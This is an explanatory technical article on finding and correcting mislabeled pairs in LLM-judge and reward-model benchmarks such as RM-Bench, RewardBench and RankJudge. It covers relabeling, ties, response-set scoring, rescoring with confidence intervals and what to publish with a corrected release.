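RM-Bench's hard chat section is the worst affected subset, because its pairs kept their labels after GPT-4o rewrote the responses. RewardBench's MT-Bench pairs are also flagged often, despite manual verification. Their labels come from the scores of a judge that is now outdated. Questions where competent people can defend different answers are the next most affected, such as JudgeBench's knowledge pairs and RankJudge's requests for clarification. These pairs are more often ambiguous than mislabeled, so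 correcting labels would help less.

Hard mathematics and coding come out much better, at least when someone can check the answer. But a low rate of bad labels doesn't mean that few of a strong judge's failures come from them. Setting Land and Bikel's flag rates beside the failure rates that Li and colleagues measured on a sample of RM-Bench shows why:

| RM-Bench section | Pairs flagged | GPT-6's failure rate | JEV's failure rate |
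|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, easy | 15% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| Chat, normal | 13% | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Chat, hard | 32% | 22.6% | 31.8% |
| Code, easy | 10% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Code, normal | 12% | 10.0% | 27.4% |
| Code, hard | 12% | 10.6% | 32.4% |
| Math, easy | 2% | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| Math, normal | 1% | 3.7% | 19.9% |
| Math, hard | 3% | 3.4% | 26.8% |

JEV fails 27% of the hard math comparisons and the flag rate is 3%, so flagged pairs can explain only a small part of its failures. The rest must be its own mistakes or bad pairs that the method missed. GPT-6 fails only 3.4%, so flagged pairs could account for most of its failures. In easy chat, GPT-6 fails three times as often as JEV, although it is the better judge almost everywhere else. This suggests that some easy chat labels mark the more elaborate response as better even when it is wrong.

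The flag rates closely match GPT-6's failure rates partly because the method flags pairs that strong models fail. The two studies also used different samples, so the flagged pairs and the pairs GPT-6 failed may not be the same. GPT-6's failure rate on hard math amounts to 11 of 321 comparisons, few enough for a mathematician to check by hand.

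## Correcting the test set and rescoring the judges

After the review, the maintainer decides what to do with each pair and recalculates the judges' scores. Either step can go wrong even if every expert verdict is right. For example, flipping a label can mark another wrong answer as the winner, and a correction based on one judge's failures favors that judge over the others.

### What to do with a reviewed pair

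| What the reviewers found | What to do | Do the judges have to run again? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Keep the pair | No |
| The rejected response is better | Relabel | No |
| A small edit would leave one winner | Repair the prompt or a response | Yes |
| The responses are equally good or equally bad | Score as a tie | Yes, unless judges could already call ties |
| Experts defend different verdicts | Score against the spread of opinion | Usually |
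| There is no winner and no sensible repair | Remove the pair | No |

A correctly labeled pair stays in the benchmark no matter how many judges get it wrong. Storing the reviewers' reason with the pair helps, because otherwise the next maintainer will see the same failures and suspect the label again. If the reviewers couldn't tell which response was better, the pair should stay out of the score until a more specialized reviewer has looked at it.

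Relabeling is appropriate only when the rejected response is better under the stated criterion, as in the Jupiter pair. It doesn't help with the JudgeBench hawk problem, where both responses give a wrong distance. Items with four responses need an extra check, because the newly chosen response has to be better than all three others. In the RewardBench 2 prompt that asks for ten palindromes, none of the four responses meets the requirement, so no label would be correct.

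Both of those items could be repaired. A maintainer could rewrite one hawk response to evaluate the integral and get 209.1 m. Sometimes adding a few words to the prompt is enough, such as "using real numbers only" in the question about the geometric mean of 8 and −10. But the judges' old verdicts were about a different text, and the repaired pair may be easier or harder than the original.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) made this kind of repair to examples from fifteen popular benchmarks. The resulting "platinum benchmarks" have as few label errors and ambiguous questions as possible. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary math word problems in the revised sets. Label errors had obscured those failures, since a few real mistakes are hard to notice among many answers wrongly marked as mistakes.

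A tie label suits pairs in which both responses are correct, such as the RM-Bench question about an even function. But it only helps if the judges were allowed to call a tie. If they had to pick a response, the maintainer can only give every judge half a point, which produces the same ranking as removing the pair.

Removing a pair takes the least work of the options and is the easiest to overuse. It makes sense for the JudgeBench question on opinion leaders, because repairing that question would mean guessing which textbook its author had in mind. If many removals come from one section, the benchmark gradually stops covering that subject, so the maintainer should report how many pairs each section lost.

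### Scoring when several verdicts are defensible

Some pairs are worth keeping even though experts disagree about them, particularly if the judge will work on matters of taste. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan and colleagues) proposes asking people and judges for every verdict they would accept, instead of only the one they prefer, and calls the collected answers a "response set".

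Suppose ten experts review the bakery pair. Four would accept only the verdict that "Two Sisters Bread" is better, one would accept only "Rise and Rye", and five would accept either. Nine of the ten therefore accept the first verdict and six accept the second, which gives the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.6). The maintainer collects the same numbers for a judge by asking it several times, and measures the distance between the two:

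error = (judge's first number − 0.9)² + (judge's second number − 0.6)².

One judge accepts each verdict exactly as often as the experts do, so its error is 0. Another always accepts "Two Sisters Bread" and never accepts "Rise and Rye", so its acceptance rates are 1 and 0, and its error is 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37.

A conventional gold label can reverse the ranking of these two judges. If the experts had to pick one name and the five who accept either split evenly, "Two Sisters Bread" would win by 6.5 votes to 3.5 on average and become the label. The second judge always matches that label. If the first judge picks "Rise and Rye" whenever it finds both names acceptable, it fails the pair 60% of the time, even though it agrees with the experts about which verdicts are reasonable.

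The experts' forced votes can't reveal the problem, because the same 65 to 35 split could also come from a group in which 65% accept only the first name and 35% accept only the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions specify what to do when more than one verdict is reasonable. Their first recommendation is therefore to add a clearly defined option, such as "Tie" for pairs, and tell reviewers and judges when to use it.

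Tests of the approach covered 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures did up to about 30% worse in later use than judges chosen by response sets. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice and Mistral Small came second from last, but Mistral Small's filtering decisions agreed most closely with people's.

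There is good evidence that judges settle such cases differently. When judges rated a summary as not fluent, the chance that they would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. How people settle these cases is less certain, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating, and tried a range of values. The 30% is the worst case across those values, so a particular benchmark may well lose much less. The models were also older.

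Response sets take more effort to collect, but a maintainer doesn't need them for every pair. In these experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how people turn response sets into forced choices, and the resulting judge selection was almost as good as with complete data.

If only forced votes are available, as in *TASTE*, the best of the measures tested was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human votes to the judge's:

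D = Σ h ln(h / j).

Here h is the share of people who chose a verdict, j is the share of the judge's repeated answers that chose it, and the sum covers all the verdicts. If people split 65 to 35, a judge that splits 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.005, and one that splits 95 to 5 has a divergence of 0.43. A judge that never picks the minority verdict has an infinite divergence, so the maintainer has to add a small amount to each share. This measure did nearly as well as response sets as long as people who had chosen the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one no more than about 20% or 30% of the time.

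### A full rescoring

Suppose a judge disagrees with 140 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels, so its recorded accuracy is 86.0%. Experts review the 140 pairs and find that 45 labels are wrong, 75 are right, and 20 pairs have no winner. The maintainer removes those 20 pairs. As a control, the experts also review a random sample of 100 of the 860 pairs where the judge agrees with the label, and find one wrong label.

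One error in 100 suggests about 8.6 errors among all 860 agreements. The judge shares each of those errors, so they come off its score:

| Step | Judge's points | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 860 | 1,000 | 86.0% |
| Correct the 45 wrong labels | 905 | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| Remove the 20 pairs without a winner | 905 | 980 | 92.3% |
| Subtract the estimated 8.6 shared errors | 896.4 | 980 | 91.5% |

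The estimated accuracy is therefore about 91.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for one error in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. At the upper end, about 47 of the 860 undisputed labels would be wrong, leaving 905 − 47 = 858 points out of 980, or 87.6%. At the lower end, the judge would score 92.2%. The review found 45 corrections in the judge's favor, but with so few controls the maintainer can't rule out a similar number against it. The data are consistent with an improvement of anywhere from less than two points to six.

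More controls would narrow the interval. If the experts checked 400 agreements and found four wrong labels, the estimate would still be 91.5%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 90% to 92%. At fifteen minutes per pair for each of two experts, the extra 300 pairs would take 150 hours of expert time. A maintainer who can't get that much time can still publish the wider interval.

The result also depends on how the 20 pairs without a winner are scored. The estimate would be 90.6% if they kept half a point each and 89.6% if they counted as failures. These choices can affect the result as much as a new generation of judges, so the maintainer should make them before seeing the scores.

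Removing ambiguous pairs only from the disagreements introduces a small bias. A judge matches an arbitrary label about half the time, so if 20 such pairs are among the disagreements, there are probably about 20 more among the agreements. A control sample of 100 would have roughly a 10% chance of missing all of them. Removing those 20 as well would lower the estimate only slightly, to 91.3%.

On the corrected file, the judge scores 904 out of 980, or 92.2%. This differs from the 91.5% estimate because the maintainer can fix the one wrong label found in the control sample, but doesn't know where the other seven or eight are. Both numbers are useful, because other people can reproduce the 92.2%, but the 91.5% is the better estimate of accuracy.

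To rank judges, experts should review the pairs where any of the judges disagrees with the label, along with controls from the pairs that none of them disputed. For example, two equally good judges might both score 86.0% on a 1,000-pair benchmark with 54 wrong labels. Each disagrees with 45 of the wrong labels, but only 36 of these are the same for both judges. If experts review only the first judge's failures, they correct the 45 labels it disagreed with, and it gains 45 correct answers. The second judge gains 36 and loses the 9 where it had agreed with the wrong label, for a net gain of 27. The first judge now leads by 1.8 percentage points only because experts reviewed its failures and not the second judge's.

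### Dropping the hardest pairs automatically

Tang and colleagues avoid most of this work in RankJudge by dropping the hardest 5% of pairs without reading them and recalculating the cut whenever the panel of judges changes. This takes almost no effort, and it works for a benchmark that a program regenerates regularly, because a careful review would soon be out of date.

Removing the pairs barely changes the ranking. With 21 judges, a rank correlation of 0.997 allows at most two swaps between neighbors, and the top ten contains the same judges either way. This is only a modest argument for removing the pairs, because it means the removal did little good as well as little harm.

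The main objection is that the cut also discards valid hard pairs, which are the best ones for separating strong judges. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and their own rating formula gives an idea of its size. The two highest-rated judges in RankJudge are Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1959 points, and GPT-5.5, at 1867. Their expected results on correctly labeled pairs of different difficulty are:

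| Rating of the pair | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 849 (typical invented answer) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |
| 1525 (typical failure to ask for clarification) | 92.4% | 87.7% | 4.7 points |
| 1900 (a very hard pair) | 58.4% | 45.3% | 13.1 points |

A pair rated 1900 separates the two judges nearly three times as well as one rated 1525, and the easiest pairs hardly separate them at all. The correlation of 0.997 doesn't resolve this objection, because it covers all 21 judges, and most of them are too far apart for any small set of pairs to reorder them. Someone choosing between the top two judges only needs to know how those two compare, which barely affects the correlation.

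Tang and colleagues also reranked the judges with Empirical Interaction Propagation, a method that gives extra credit for solving pairs that strong judges fail. The order was similar (rank correlations of 0.944 to 0.953), which they take to mean that the usual rating doesn't overlook a group of informative hard pairs. But going by the Kendall's τ they report, the two methods order roughly 15 to 19 of the 210 pairs of judges differently, and their top threes share only two judges. So the weight given to hard pairs does seem to matter somewhat for individual judges' ranks.

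The cut also changes what the benchmark tests. Of the 34 dropped pairs, 23 involve an assistant that should have asked for clarification. The cut removed 18% of the pairs with this flaw and 2% of all the others. Many of the 23 were probably mislabeled, since the audit had found labels for this flaw especially unreliable. But a correctly labeled pair with this flaw was also much more likely to be dropped than a correctly labeled pair with an invented answer.

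Cutting pairs automatically is a reasonable temporary measure when nobody can review them, but this set is small enough to review. At fifteen minutes per pair, two experts could each read all 34 in a combined 17 hours, or perhaps twice that for long conversations, and return the valid ones to the benchmark.

### When corrections change the ranking

Corrections sometimes have much larger effects than they did in RankJudge. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K's original school mathematics questions. About 5% of those questions were invalid, and after Vendrow and colleagues revised the set, the model ranked second from the top.

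GSM8K tests models that answer questions, not judges, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a test has 950 valid items and 50 with wrong labels. Model X gets 98% of the valid items right and matches 5 of the wrong labels, for a total of 936. Model Y gets 96% of the valid items right and matches 30 of the wrong labels, for a total of 942. Y leads on the full test, but removing the 50 mislabeled items puts X ahead, 98% to 96%.

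This can happen when the models' real accuracies are close together and they score differently on the bad items. Most good models could already solve nearly all of GSM8K, so a few questions could move a model many places. A jump from near the bottom to second place may reflect only a small change in score. RankJudge's judges span nearly 1,200 rating points, and nearly all of them fail the hardest pairs, so removing those pairs affects each judge about equally. RankJudge's ranking survived correction, but a maintainer can't assume that another ranking will, especially if the leading judges are within a few points of each other.

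Concern about mislabeled test sets predates language-model judges. In *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found an average label error rate of about 3% across ten widely used test sets. Truong and colleagues credit the paper with showing that even a small share of wrong labels can substantially distort model rankings.

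### Agreement with wrong labels as a warning sign

Confirmed wrong labels are worth keeping after the correction because they provide another test of the judges. An accurate judge should disagree with most of them. If a judge matches many of them, something other than good judgment must explain the matches.

Land and Bikel noticed Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B this way. It has a high score on RewardBench 2 but matched 78% of the flagged labels, about twice its peers' rate. Guessing would match about half the labels on ordinary pairs and a quarter on items with four responses, so the model agreed with bad labels more often than chance.

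Skywork trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks use many of the same sources, so benchmark material could plausibly have leaked into the training data. The developers could also have tuned the model too closely to public benchmarks, by choosing the version that scored best on them or by training on synthetic data modeled on them. The model may also share the labelers' habits, such as a preference for refusals or for a particular format, without having been trained on their labels.

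The other five reward models in the study showed no such pattern, so it doesn't seem to be a general result of training on preferences. The pattern also didn't appear on factual multiple-choice questions, which suggests a cause specific to preference data. Skywork has not released this model's training data, so Land and Bikel couldn't check for overlap. They treat the figure as a reason to inspect the training data and how developers selected the model, not as proof of contamination.

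To help separate the causes, a maintainer could write unpublished pairs that reproduce the same kind of labeling mistake, such as a harmless request where one response refuses. A judge that shares the labelers' habits should still prefer the refusal. A judge that had only memorized the old labels should do no worse on the new pairs than other judges.

The calculation needs wrong labels from the control sample as well as from the disagreements. In the rescoring example, the judge matched none of the 45 wrong labels found among its failures, because the maintainer had selected pairs where it disagreed with the label. With the estimated 8.6 shared errors included, the judge matched an estimated 16% of all the wrong labels, but the interval runs from about 3% to 51%. A maintainer with so few controls couldn't tell a very independent judge from one that does no better than chance on the mislabeled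 pairs.

### What to publish with the corrected set

People will go on citing old scores and copying old labels, so a corrected release has to make clear what changed. It should include:

- a new version number, with the old version still available, so that readers know which labels produced a score
- a record of every changed or removed pair, with its old label, the decision, the reason and the reviewers' separate verdicts
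- the way the maintainer chose pairs for review, the size of the control sample, and an estimate of the errors that remain
- every judge's score before and after the correction, with the number of pairs behind each score
- the judges' verdicts on individual pairs, so that others can repeat the analysis when stronger judges appear

For the judge in the example, the entry could read: "86.0% on version 1 (1,000 pairs); 92.2% on version 2 (980 pairs); estimated accuracy 91.5%, 95% interval 87.6% to 92.2%, based on 100 controls." If the maintainer repaired any pairs, the scores on those should appear separately, because they have no counterparts in version 1. Benchmarks that recalculate an automatic cut should also record which pairs were in use for each score, because adding another judge to the panel can change a judge's score.

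Land and Bikel have done part of this by publishing, item by item, the answers and justifications of the models they tested, along with a separate dataset of the items they had detected as mislabeled or subjective. The maintainers of the original benchmarks can review that dataset, though many entries rest on a model's verdict and still need an expert's. Maintainers should also send confirmed corrections to the datasets their pairs came from and to any benchmarks that have copied them. Otherwise the hawk problem, for example, could be fixed in JudgeBench but keep its wrong answer key in MMLU-Pro, and the next benchmark builder could copy the error from there.
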